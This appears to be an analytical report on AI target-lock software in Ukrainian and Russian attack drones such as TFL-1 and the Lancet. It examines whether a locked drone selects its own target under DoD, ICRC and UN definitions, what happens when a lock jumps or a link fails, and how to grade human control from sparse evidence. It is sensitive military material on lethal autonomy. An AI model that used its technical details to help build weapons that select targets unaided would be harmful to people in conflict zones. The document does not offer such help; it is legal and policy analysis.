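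Some drones do recover after going off course. The Kyiv Independent watched a trial in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car and sent the pictures to the D4, a cheap attack drone that used them to find the same car. Light rain blurred the D4's camera, and it flew off course for about 20 minutes. Its operators did not intervene, and it eventually corrected itself and reached the car. The engineers considered this a success. Over a battlefield with villages nearby, flying off course for 20 minutes would be serious even if the drone eventually found its target.

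### The modules in use

The best documented module is The Fourth Law's TFL-1, which the company announced in July 2025. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* carries a company announcement in which the commander of Ukraine's 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade said the brigade's pilots had already been flying drones with TFL-1 since March 2025. Like VGI-9, TFL-1 has a cruise mode for flying through jamming.

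Sources differ on how far from the target TFL-1 takes over. The company usually says 500 metres, RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde, says 400 to 500, and ukrainesarmsmonitor says 500 to 1,000 for the Lupynis-10. For Ukrainian guidance software in general, Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports 100 to 1,000 metres. These figures probably mean the distance from which a lock can work, since a pilot may well fly closer before locking on. In the test that WhoWhatWhy attended, an employee asked for an attack from 200 metres.

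The prices are more consistent. The Kyiv Independent puts The Fourth Law's module at roughly $70, within the range the company gave CSIS. According to ukrainesarmsmonitor, the module adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, and the Lupynis-10 sells for about $480 with the module included. That puts the module at $44 to $80. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, gave Euromaidan Press a higher estimate of about $150 per drone for simple AI targeting.

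Auterion, an American company, makes a competing system called Skynode S. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* mentions a $50 million Pentagon deployment of it. In July, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) reported that Germany was paying for 50,000 FPV drones that combine airframes from Ukraine's SkyFall with Auterion's targeting software. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, also sells target-lock software for FPV drones.

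Russia's Lancet had machine vision by the second half of 2023. Stepanenko reports that the developers of the Tyuvik, a cheaper Russian light attack drone, showed it in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. They say a person determines the target and the drone carries out the strike by itself, without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot. A TFL-1 attack divides the work the same way, but the evidence for the Tyuvik comes entirely from its developers.

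### "Raw, unfinished tech"

Ukrainian units' early interest in target lock didn't last. Viktor Sakharchuk, chief executive of the guidance company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian forces first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, and that interest had fallen sharply by June. He blamed a competitor that had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. He said units set them up badly, saw that the guidance didn't work and stopped buying. His account of a competitor should be treated with some caution, but soldiers made much the same complaints a year later.

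Stepanenko's report of 2 June 2025 for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, concluded that neither army had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It applied a strict standard, under which drones with target lock weren't fully AI-enabled because they relied on a person to distinguish targets. The report also found problems with target lock itself. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said that it worked only moderately well on the drones used near the front. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away.

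This is hard to reconcile with what developers told CSIS only a few months earlier, that recognition worked at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions. Different cameras probably explain part of the gap, and salesmanship may explain some of it too. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

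Soldiers who spoke to Euromaidan Press in 2025 mostly agreed with the sceptical manufacturer. Bohdan, a drone pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. Others said it worked poorly in hills and forests and best on flat, open land. Volkov described an operation in the Kharkiv region in which drones were sent against a concealed vehicle and their software activated only after the first hit. Volkov found such systems most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible. Many units preferred fibre-optic drones.

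These people were describing more than one product, and the 58th Brigade's commander praised TFL-1 in the same year. In 2025 the quality of a lock seems to have depended heavily on which maker's module a unit had and whether its pilots had been trained to use it.

By that autumn, the Kyiv Independent was describing AI as fairly standard on FPV drones, mostly as target lock. Official approvals and large orders followed in 2026. Ukraine's armed forces can buy a drone in bulk only after it passes an approval step called codification. In April, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reported that the UB60D had passed with TFL-1 on board. The Kolibri 10 Advance passed in July, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). That month, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed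 to $500* (Amir, 2026) described the Vyriy 15, a $500-class drone with terminal guidance, which had reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 kilometres away.

The number of users has grown too. Around the turn of 2026, ukrainesarmsmonitor counted more than 30 military formations with TFL-1. In December, Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reported that more than 70 units used the merged company's autonomy systems. It also reported that the two companies' products were on hundreds of thousands of drones, but those products include ordinary and thermal cameras, so the number of drones with guidance software must be smaller.

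Germany's order of 50,000 drones is five times the number of AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024, but it would last only about a week at the rate at which Ukrainian forces used FPV drones in 2025. Supply may grow. *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine* (Singsit, 2026) reported in November that the two companies plan to build large numbers of drones for Ukraine at a new German factory.

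So Stepanenko's finding about scale is out of date for target lock. The complaints about quality are harder to judge, because approvals and orders show that armies want the software, but not how often a lock holds on a truck in a forest. Sellers claim much higher hit rates, but a hit rate doesn't separate lost locks from other causes of failure.

Some newer drones no longer need a pilot to mark the target. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Khartiia Brigade's Bumblebee drone, which comes from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software recognises a target from a database, locks on and flies the drone to it, with or without a pilot. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, published with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, reports that Russian forces also use drones and missiles that lock on automatically and continue after losing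 their link. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July.

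## Whether a locked drone selects its own target

The Fourth Law maintains that a human selects the target in every attack with target lock. If so, a drone with target lock isn't an autonomous weapon under most definitions, and the strictest rules don't apply to it. Whether a human selects the target in every such attack depends on what counts as selecting a target and on what the software does when it loses the object the pilot marked.

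### What "select" and "engage" mean

The US Department of Defense's revised Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". It doesn't define "engage", which in military usage means to attack. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention.

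The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. A determination is a decision, whereas an identification may only be a match between a picture and a description. The newer wording therefore arguably makes it easier to conclude that a drone's software has selected a target.

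Weapons with terminal guidance usually fall into a separate category, semi-autonomous weapons. Such a weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles and missiles that lock on only after launch. The latter may be unable to distinguish the right ship from the wrong one, so the directive relies on the crew's tactics to maximize the chance that only the targets the operator selected are in view when the missile's sensor switches on.

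The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. It probably would not cover an FPV drone that a pilot steers into a truck through a fibre-optic cable either, but it would cover the same drone fitted with target lock.

The 2023 revision also defined a "specific target group". Under this definition, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, and reports that the term had caused considerable confusion.

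The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. According to Sari, between 2015 and 2018 it explained selecting as searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting a target. The ICRC probably meant these as the steps of one process, and with target lock a person carries out most of them. Target-lock software does track the target, so if any one step were enough, every locked drone would be an autonomous weapon, as would many missiles.

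The directive's two categories can overlap. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is *intended* to do. A drone meant to hit only marked objects, but which can end up attacking others, seems to fit both definitions. The group's chair read the UN text of September 2026 as leaning towards a definition based on capability.

### The argument that a lock is not autonomy

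The usual case for treating target lock as something less than autonomy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.
2. With target lock, a person picks the object.
3. So a drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon.

The first premise is close to all of the definitions above, but it could refer either to what a weapon can do or to what it does in a particular attack. If a module can also find targets unaided, a pilot marking the target in one attack doesn't show that the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive requires senior approval for most weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

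The second premise is true at the moment of the lock, but the conclusion is about the whole attack. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the drone attacks the object the person picked. People rarely state this premise, but much of the disagreement about target lock is about it.

### Sari on selection and verification

Sari's working paper is the most detailed recent legal analysis of target selection. It doesn't discuss target lock on FPV drones, but it offers a way to work out what the drones' software contributes to selecting a target.

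Sari starts from military practice. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff find possible targets, build a file on each, check the quality of the intelligence and decide whether the target is lawful. A commander then approves a ranked list. Just before the attack, someone must confirm that the object in view is the approved target. Soldiers use a shorter version of this process for targets that appear suddenly. Selection is therefore a series of steps that narrows a pool of candidates, and machines can take over some steps while people keep others.

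A weapon could in principle carry out the whole series itself, but Sari considers this unrealistic for now. At the other extreme, a weapon that attacks one object people have already chosen selects nothing. The legally difficult weapons lie between these extremes. People choose a category, such as hostile radars, and the weapon finds a member of it to attack. In a footnote relevant to target lock, Sari adds that a homing missile joins this middle group if its user widens the search so that it may strike any member of a class within an area.

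Diplomats at the UN talks argued for two years over whether to list "identify" as a separate function alongside "select" and "engage". Sari found at least five meanings of "identify" in their discussions, ranging from detecting that something is there to judging that it is a lawful target. Sari wanted the group to drop the word, read "select" broadly, and focus on which tasks people do before activation and which they leave to the weapon. The group kept all three verbs in the text it adopted in September.

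The second half of the paper is about a legal duty. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Sari breaks this duty into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target is lawful
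- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three tasks were about, which Sari calls individuation

The duty applies to a particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the vehicle in front of the camera is one, as Sari argues in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). The duty also continues until the attack. Norway's military manual, for instance, requires soldiers to re-identify a person they have lost sight of.

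Users therefore can't finish verifying a target when they launch a weapon that will choose its own, because there isn't yet an object to verify. Harpy's users decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets and load their signals into its library. Harpy then gathers data, checks the match and selects a particular radar. Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise types of target with a camera. If users send such a weapon to search an area, it has to do more of the verification. It relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for what makes an object a lawful target, and it has to track the object until it strikes.

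People also can't complete the assessment of proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive) until there is a particular target. Sari sees three options once the weapon has found a target. It can return control to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, which current AI can't do well enough. Or it can break off any attack that would raise a question it can't handle, which makes it less useful.

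Sari's view conflicts with the ICRC's position that people must make the legal determinations and can't delegate them to a machine. If a weapon selects its own targets, people would have to make those determinations when they activate it, for every strike that might follow. Sari replies that if only people may verify and there is nothing to verify until after launch, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself doesn't draw. Sari would allow a machine to do any part of the verification that it can do to the standard the law requires of people. If people could feasibly do that part with more confidence, the law would require them to do it, other things being equal.

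The ICRC has a partial answer. If a commander knows that everything in an area that matches the weapon's target profile is military, the commander has arguably verified each possible target in advance. The ICRC's limits on area, duration and target type are meant to make that possible. But the knowledge goes out of date as soon as another vehicle enters the area, and the ICRC also wants information gathered up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. Sari seems right that something has to keep checking after launch.

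### A clean lock on one vehicle

Suppose a pilot marks a lone military truck at 500 metres, the link fails, and the drone hits that truck about 23 seconds later. The unstated premise holds in this case, and so does the argument. The directive expressly lists terminal guidance towards selected targets as semi-autonomous. The UN text's exemption applies because a person determined the timing and the specific target. The drone does not select a target on Sari's account either.

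A person chooses a locked drone's target, but the software still does part of the verification. The pilot gathered the information and judged the truck to be a lawful target. For those 23 seconds, though, the drone relies on the tracker alone to stay on that truck and not switch to another object. Harpy attacks as soon as it has confirmed a match, so it has no comparable delay between confirmation and attack.

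### A lock that jumps to another vehicle

Suppose the pilot marks the second truck in a convoy. The trucks overlap on the screen, the lock moves to the third, and the drone hits it. A person picked an object, so the second premise is true, but the drone attacked a different object.

Under the directive, this is an "unintended engagement", the use of force against something that commanders or operators didn't mean to target. The directive's definition of a failure covers the cause, since it includes malfunctions, decoys and unanticipated situations. The drone remains semi-autonomous because it was *intended* to hit only the marked truck.

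It is unclear whether the software selected the third truck. Arguably it did, because it compared parts of the image and applied a rule to settle on one of them, with no person involved. But the rule was meant to find the truck the pilot had marked, so the tracker may have confused two trucks without choosing a new target, much as a courier can deliver a parcel to the wrong house without choosing a new recipient. In Sari's terms, the error is one of individuation. The definitions of an autonomous weapon don't specify how to classify such a mistake.

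The duty to verify gives a clearer result. If nobody assessed the third truck, nobody verified it, however the weapon is classified. Whether the crew broke the law then depends on whether they did everything feasible beforehand. A crew that knows its locks tend to jump in traffic has less excuse for locking onto a truck with a civilian van beside it. The directive's treatment of homing missiles supports this, since it relies on crews to attack when nothing else is likely to be in view.

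If a commander had selected the whole convoy, the jump to the third truck would not affect the classification. A particular convoy can be a specific target group, so the truck would already be among the selected targets. The selection has to come before the attack, so a crew can't change the classification of a stray hit by declaring the convoy a group afterwards.

### A tap on a boxed object

Some software draws boxes around possible targets before the operator chooses one. The operator then taps a box, and the drone attacks that target. The directive allows the software in a semi-autonomous weapon to cue potential targets to operators in this way. The UN exemption should also apply, because the operator's tap determines the specific target.

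But the software has now done some of the selecting in Sari's broad sense. It searched the scene, sorted objects into types and cut the candidates down to those with boxes. If the operator can tap only on boxes, an object without a box can't become a target. If there is just one box, the operator is approving a suggestion, an arrangement Sharkey rejected as Level 3.

Military headquarters already use software that suggests targets. Sari distinguishes these decision-support systems from autonomous weapons because they apply no force and at least one human decision separates their output from an attack. SIPRI (2025) compared the two kinds of system and found that both affect the role of humans in targeting decisions. An FPV drone carries both the software that suggests the target and the warhead that destroys it, so only the operator's tap separates a suggestion from an attack.

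Some governments at the UN talks worried that if final approval counts as selection, a weapon would not count as autonomous even if a person approved every target it suggested without scrutiny. Sari thinks a broad reading of "select" solves this problem, but that is doubtful here because Sari also wants to keep the exemption for targets that people determine, and an operator determines a target even with a careless tap. The definitions depend only on whether the operator made a choice, while other criteria cover whether that choice was informed.

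### A lost target and a replacement

In the last case, the truck drives under trees and the lock breaks after the link has failed. The drone's detector searches the picture and finds a different truck 80 metres away, and the drone attacks it.

If the makers designed the drone to attack any truck it finds after losing the first, the software selects the new target under all of the definitions. It searches, matches an object to a type and attacks, as Harpy does with radars, though it may search for only a few seconds. The pilot's original choice doesn't cover the new truck, because a type of target is not a specific target group. The standard argument therefore fails, and under the directive the drone has an autonomous mode that would normally need senior approval.

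The makers may instead have designed the drone to find the same truck again by its colour, last position and direction of travel. If it then locks onto the wrong truck, the error is much like a jump, and the definitions are just as unclear about it. Someone watching from another drone would see no difference between the two attacks.

A designer can also let the user decide whether a weapon may find its own target. Rafael, which makes the SPICE-250, has said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack another object when it can't find its assigned target. The same hardware can therefore be used either to attack only a chosen target or to find its own.

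The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule, only the general requirement to break off or get further input when an attack can't go as intended. A drone that has lost its link can't get further input, so it would have to break off to meet this requirement.

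### Whether homing missiles settle the matter

The best argument that target lock is nothing new is that armies have used similar weapons for decades. The American HARM missile homes in on enemy radar signals, and when a crew fires it at a radar they have already identified, the homing only improves its aim. In March 2026 some delegations at the UN talks objected that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armies already use lawfully. If a lock made a weapon autonomous, the category would include so many old missiles that it would no longer distinguish the weapons people are worried about. Even when a heat-seeking missile chases a flare instead of a jet, people normally say that it missed, not that it selected the flare.

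A pilot with target lock may have more control than a crew firing a missile that locks on after launch. The pilot sees the target through the drone's camera before locking on and can call off the attack while the link lasts, whereas the missile crew has to anticipate what the missile will find.

The strongest opposing argument is that a jump or a replacement lets software choose the target without anyone deciding that it should, or even knowing that it has. After link loss, the crew may count the strike as a success. The comparison with HARM also obscures how much a missile's safety depends on the kind of target it is built to detect. A HARM that strikes the wrong emitter will probably still hit something military, but a drone that strikes the wrong truck may hit a civilian one. A flare is a poor comparison for a second truck because the truck may have people in it.

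Both replies have merit, but they address different questions. The comparison with missiles shows that a lock by itself doesn't make a drone autonomous. It doesn't show that a drone may search for another target when it loses its lock, and Sari's footnote about widened searches suggests that a missile that did so would no longer count as semi-autonomous either.

### Which cases the definitions settle

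The clean lock and the tap fall outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon, although the tap does so only because the definitions set no standard for the quality of the human's choice. A drone designed to replace a lost target with another of the same type meets the definitions. The jump and the failed attempt to find the same object again are unresolved, because the definitions don't establish whether software that mistakes one object for another has selected the second object.

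Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions need an update. A useful update for target lock would be to restore the 2012 rule on lost communications and apply it to any broken lock. Designers would then have to show that a drone that loses its target doesn't go on to attack another. Until then, classifying a drone requires knowing how its makers or users have set it to respond to a lost target.

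## The Lancet and the gap between capability and use

Outsiders usually can't see how a drone is set to behave when it loses its target or its link. For the Russian Lancet, they have had to work from brochures, strike videos, statements to the Russian press and parts of downed weapons. These sources often conflict on how much the weapon does by itself.

A weapon may have latent capabilities, which are functions its users never switch on. The most important one here is attacking without human approval. A Lancet might have software that could find and strike a gun unaided, even though its crew flies it by hand in every attack. If the Lancet were graded by capability, the grade would describe attacks that never happened. A grade based on use could become wrong as soon as someone changed a setting.

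The Lancet's capabilities are hard to establish because most of the evidence comes from its manufacturer, ZALA Aero. An assessor has to work out whether the weapon can do what ZALA claims, and then whether crews let it do so.

Even an unused capability can affect control. In a June 2023 article on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts warned that stress could worsen operators' automation bias, and that an army with access to such a capability may eventually use it to gain an advantage. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2023 that loitering munitions without a human in the loop were "a logical and inevitable next step".

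### A catalogue built from open sources

Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) covers the 24 weapons on which they based their report on loitering munitions, published a month later. They drew on marketing material, defence ministry statements, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts. They started with material from manufacturers and ministries where possible, and Russian and Mandarin speakers helped with the Russian and Chinese weapons.

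Each entry has separate headings for autonomous attack and for human control over targeting. An entry can therefore contain two inconsistent descriptions, and Watts and Bode usually keep both without reconciling them.

Watts and Bode give three reasons for caution. Public information has gaps, and they had neither used the weapons nor watched a test, so they call their entries indicative. People also use "autonomy" to mean different things, which makes the sources vague and sometimes contradictory. Finally, they didn't know the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. They could list automated features but couldn't tell whether anyone used them in combat.

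Manufacturers make the problem worse because they have reasons both to exaggerate and to downplay autonomy. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" until a UN panel suggested in 2021 that the drone had attacked fighters in Libya without human supervision. STM then described strikes as fully performed by the operator. The change in wording doesn't show whether STM had changed the drone.

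Reports can also attribute a capability to the wrong weapon. Many English-language reports say the KUB, another ZALA loitering munition, has AI that recognises targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a Kalashnikov fact sheet about an AI system that ZALA was developing. The fact sheet doesn't mention the KUB.

### Two descriptions of the same weapon

According to the catalogue, the Lancet-3 weighs 12 kilograms, has a range of 40 kilometres and can fly for 40 minutes. ZALA advertised it as "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". Officials at Rostec, the state conglomerate that includes Kalashnikov, made similar claims in 2022. One called the weapon "highly autonomous", and Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, said it could conduct reconnaissance and attack autonomously.

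Watts and Bode record that an operator can fly the Lancet by hand and inspect a target on live video before striking it. The crew can also send it to set coordinates or use what its makers called "combined technology". The journalist David Hambling took that phrase to mean that the weapon flies to a holding area and then finds a target with its camera, without human guidance. If he was right, this mode is the Lancet's latent capability.

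But the "given target" in ZALA's slogan could simply be a gun whose position the crew has already entered, in which case most of the autonomy is navigation. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, pointed out that the autonomy that manufacturers advertise is often just flight corrections towards a target that a person identified.

The Lancet-3 is one of the two weapons Bode and Watts linked to AI, but it isn't among the eight they list as advertised or described with target-recognition software. The KUB is on that list, despite their doubts about its AI. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since software can track an object without recognising it, but the counts are a weak basis for deciding what a Lancet could do in 2023.

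The evidence of how crews used the weapon is better. They attacked tanks, artillery, air defences and radars, with varying accuracy. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti also reported attacks on troops in open fortifications, woods and houses. In several videos, soldiers run from the target seconds before impact. The scene can therefore change after an operator has inspected it, even when the attack goes as planned.

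### What the wider study found

Most of the 24 weapons reportedly let the operator call off an attack, though the Lancet-3 entry lists no such function. Fourteen of the 24 had target profiles that included people, and 18 were advertised for use in populated areas. The anti-armour and anti-personnel types could fly for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

Bode and Watts concluded that automated functions had made the quality of human control uncertain and appeared to have already reduced it. The catalogue supports the claim about uncertainty well, but it is weaker evidence of a decline because they had no measure of how carefully operators checked targets, in 2023 or with older weapons. Their argument for a decline rests mainly on the greater distance and time between launch and strike, and on what is known about people who supervise automated systems under pressure.

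Besides proposing rules on human assessment and machine learning, they asked governments to publish more about how people control these weapons and how operators are trained. They also wanted weapons that work autonomously kept out of populated areas, and suggested measures that would make a weapon deactivate or destroy itself if its link broke. ZALA now advertises the Lancet's ability to continue an attack after losing its link.

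### From "target locked" to vehicle names

In autumn 2023, Lancet videos began to show a box around the target and the words "target locked". The box could move with the target, so some algorithm was tracking it. But Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* points out that a video can't show whether the software was steering the weapon or only highlighting the target while an operator steered.

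The Institute for the Study of War (2025) treats the Lancet-3 as the first Russian drone with machine vision. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* finds no real confirmation of the 2023 claims beyond promotional videos and Russian media, and says drones were still flown manually that year. Both could be right if the software existed but crews seldom relied on it.

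The January 2024 video in which a lock moved from a vehicle to a pile of debris is more informative. An operator flying by hand would have had little reason to aim at debris, so the strike suggests that the software was steering. It also shows that nobody corrected the error in time. Perhaps the link had failed, the operator wasn't watching closely, or only a few seconds were left. These explanations have different implications for human control, and the video doesn't show which is correct.

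By mid-February, the box and the words had disappeared from new videos. Hambling inferred that ZALA had released the software too early and then withdrawn it. Three specialists told Breaking Defense that this was probably right. One of them, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, had called the Lancet's autonomy claims unverified. Another, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation was possible. The box and the words could also have disappeared because the Russians changed which videos they published or how they edited them.

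If there was a withdrawal, it was short. On 1 March, SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the display now showed vehicle names, such as the Leopard 2 tank and the 2S1 Gvozdika self-propelled gun, instead of a generic lock label. This is fairly good evidence of a detector, because a simple tracker can't identify vehicle types. It doesn't show how often the names were correct. Even a correct name doesn't establish that a vehicle is a lawful target, since both armies use the Soviet-designed Gvozdika.

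The vehicle names didn't show that the Lancet had begun to choose its own targets, either. Scout drones still found the target first. A detector in such an attack may only help the weapon stay on an object that people have already picked.

DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* identifies the Lancet's computer as a Jetson TX2, a small module that the American company NVIDIA designed for AI applications. This makes the claims about recognition more plausible, since a weapon that a person only steers by video wouldn't need such a processor. But the same module could run a tracker, a detector that waits for approval, or one that doesn't, so finding it in wreckage doesn't show which of these the Lancet used.

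### The Lancet in 2025 and 2026

By March 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) referred to the Lancet's lock-on problems in the past tense. ZALA gave the clearest description of the weapon's software to the state news agency TASS at a naval show in June 2026. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, a system called IRRA marks possible targets. Once the operator confirms one, the weapon locks onto it and follows it, and it can complete the attack if the link fails. ZALA said this shortens reaction times and reduces the crew's workload.

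This claim is more modest than the one in the old brochures. In 2022, the Lancet supposedly located and struck targets autonomously, while in 2026 a person has to confirm. The software has probably improved since, so ZALA has more likely changed how it describes the weapon than reduced what it can do.

If the statement is accurate, a person still decides on the target, but from candidates the software has marked. That is Level 2 on Sharkey's scale if the operator gets several candidates and Level 3 if the operator gets only one. The statement leaves open whether confirmation is built into every attack or is a setting that a crew or technician can turn off, and what the weapon does if it loses the confirmed target after the link fails.

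In August, the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika studied a strike video and suggested that the Lancet gathers several features of an object before attacking, then classifies it as suitable to strike. According to Lenta.ru, the channel based this on the detection range and "indirect signs", so it is an informed guess. Even if it is right, the operator may have confirmed the target before the attack began, and the video wouldn't necessarily show this.

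There is also some evidence that crews work to keep control of the weapon. Миронов (2026), in *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*, quotes a Russian operator who said they had guided Lancets "literally to the ground" with a ZALA reconnaissance drone hovering over the target and relaying the signal. This is one soldier talking to state media, but it fits the long-standing practice of pairing the two drones. A relay overhead also avoids much of the trouble that hills and buildings cause for an FPV pilot's link. A crew that goes to this effort presumably wants to see and steer, though it may also want footage of the strike.

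Other announcements from 2026 bear on control less directly:

- In July, Lenta.ru relayed a report from Voennaya Khronika of a Lancet with a new antenna. A better antenna could help an operator supervise the attack for longer, but it doesn't show whether the operator does.
- In September, ZALA said that the Lancet's drones could find targets in poor visibility, a feature that Lenta.ru described as looking through trees. This could give the operator a clearer view of the target, or lead the operator to confirm something that only the software has recognised.
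- In October, a ZALA representative told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, that the company's protected radio link worked beyond 250 kilometres. The paper also reported that loitering munitions now struck targets more than 200 kilometres away. That is five times the range in the 2023 catalogue, and covers 25 times the area.
- In November, ZALA presented Arsenal, which CNews' *ZALA представила новую бортовую платформу «Арсенал»* (2026) describes as a universal hardware and software platform. Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026) emphasises that it can guide drones to targets without satellite navigation. The Lancet-3 could already fly without it in 2023, and navigating to a target is a different task from choosing one.

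A new petrol-engined drone that resembles the Lancet also appeared at the front in October. NV's *Russian forces use new drone resembling Lancet at front* (2026) reported that its official name and specifications were unknown, although some observers called it an improved Lancet, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. An assessor should treat it as a separate configuration, because a similar shape is no evidence of similar software.

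### The six questions for the Lancet

The table separates what crews are known to have done from what ZALA claims. The 2026 column describes a Lancet with IRRA, but many Lancets in use may be older.

| Question | As known in 2023 | As known in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the target? | An operator, where attacks are documented. Use of an autonomous mode: unknown. | An operator confirms a target that software has marked, according to ZALA. Whether the weapon can skip this step: unknown. |
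| What does that person know? | What live video shows, often with a reconnaissance drone's view as well. Time to check and quality of training: unknown. | The same, plus the software's markings. How often these are wrong: unknown. |
| What limits apply to target type, area and time? | Range of 40 km and 40 minutes in the air. Crews attacked military equipment and reportedly troops, including in houses. Limits set by orders: unknown. | Longer range claimed for loitering munitions, with no clear figure for each version. Limits set by orders: unknown. |
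| Can anyone intervene? | Yes, by manual control while the link lasts. A dedicated abort function: unknown. | Probably, while the link lasts, and a relay drone can extend it. After link loss, no. |
| How predictable is the weapon? | Accuracy varied in published videos. Test results: unknown. | One documented lock moved to debris in 2024. Performance of the current software: unknown. |
| Is there a record that would let others hold someone to account? | Video exists for many strikes. Whether anyone keeps it for investigators: unknown. | The same. Whether the software's markings and the operator's confirmation are logged: unknown. |

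The information that has come out since 2023 is mostly about what the software does. Analysts still have the same gaps in their knowledge of the Russian army's orders, training and records, because they can't learn about these from a weapon's screen or circuit boards.

The two columns also differ on link loss. In 2023 it was unclear what a Lancet would do if it lost contact with its operator. ZALA has since said that it can finish the attack, which would leave the operator unable to intervene.

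### What to do with an unknown

One way to turn such a table into a grade is to assume the least human control wherever evidence is missing. The main argument for this is that ZALA and the Russian army could fill most of the gaps, which outsiders can't do. If an unknown counted in a weapon's favour, secrecy would improve its grade. A setting can also change overnight, long before anyone outside the army notices. The UN text, as its chair read it, also tends to support this approach.

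The alternative is to grade weapons only on documented use. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims" that its weapons don't live up to, especially about autonomy. An assessor who assumed the worst in 2023 would have graded the Lancet as a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, largely because its advertisements said so. Almost any drone with a camera and a capable processor would get the same grade, and the grades would no longer be useful for telling weapons apart.

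Most documentation of the Lancet's use consists of videos that Russians chose to publish. They have little reason to release one in which the weapon hits a civilian car, and an attack that continues after link loss may leave no video from the weapon. Assessing only documented use therefore leaves out many of the cases in which control is most likely to fail.

The better approach depends on the purpose of the grade. A government deciding whether to buy or field a weapon can demand answers from the manufacturer, so it should count a missing answer against the weapon. Someone who accuses a particular crew of an unlawful attack needs evidence of what that crew did, not just of the weapon's latent capability.

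A general assessment of the Lancet should probably assume the least human control that the hardware and observed behaviour make plausible, and give the advertisements little weight. The 2026 Lancet has software that marks targets and can carry out an attack without a link, so it should count as able to attack an unconfirmed target until there is good evidence that it can't. The assessment should also state that no documented strike shows a Lancet doing this. Evidence on whether the software can skip the operator's confirmation would change this grade more than additional strike videos would.

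## Drones that choose a target by type

The Lancet has a radio link, so its operator can confirm or refuse a target. Some newer drones have no such link. Before launch, a person gives the drone a destination and a list of object types, such as trucks or fuel tanks, and the software picks a target when the drone arrives. After launch, nobody can correct the drone or see what it is about to hit. Human control then depends on limiting what types of object the drone may attack, in what area, and for how long.

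### Limits on type, area and time

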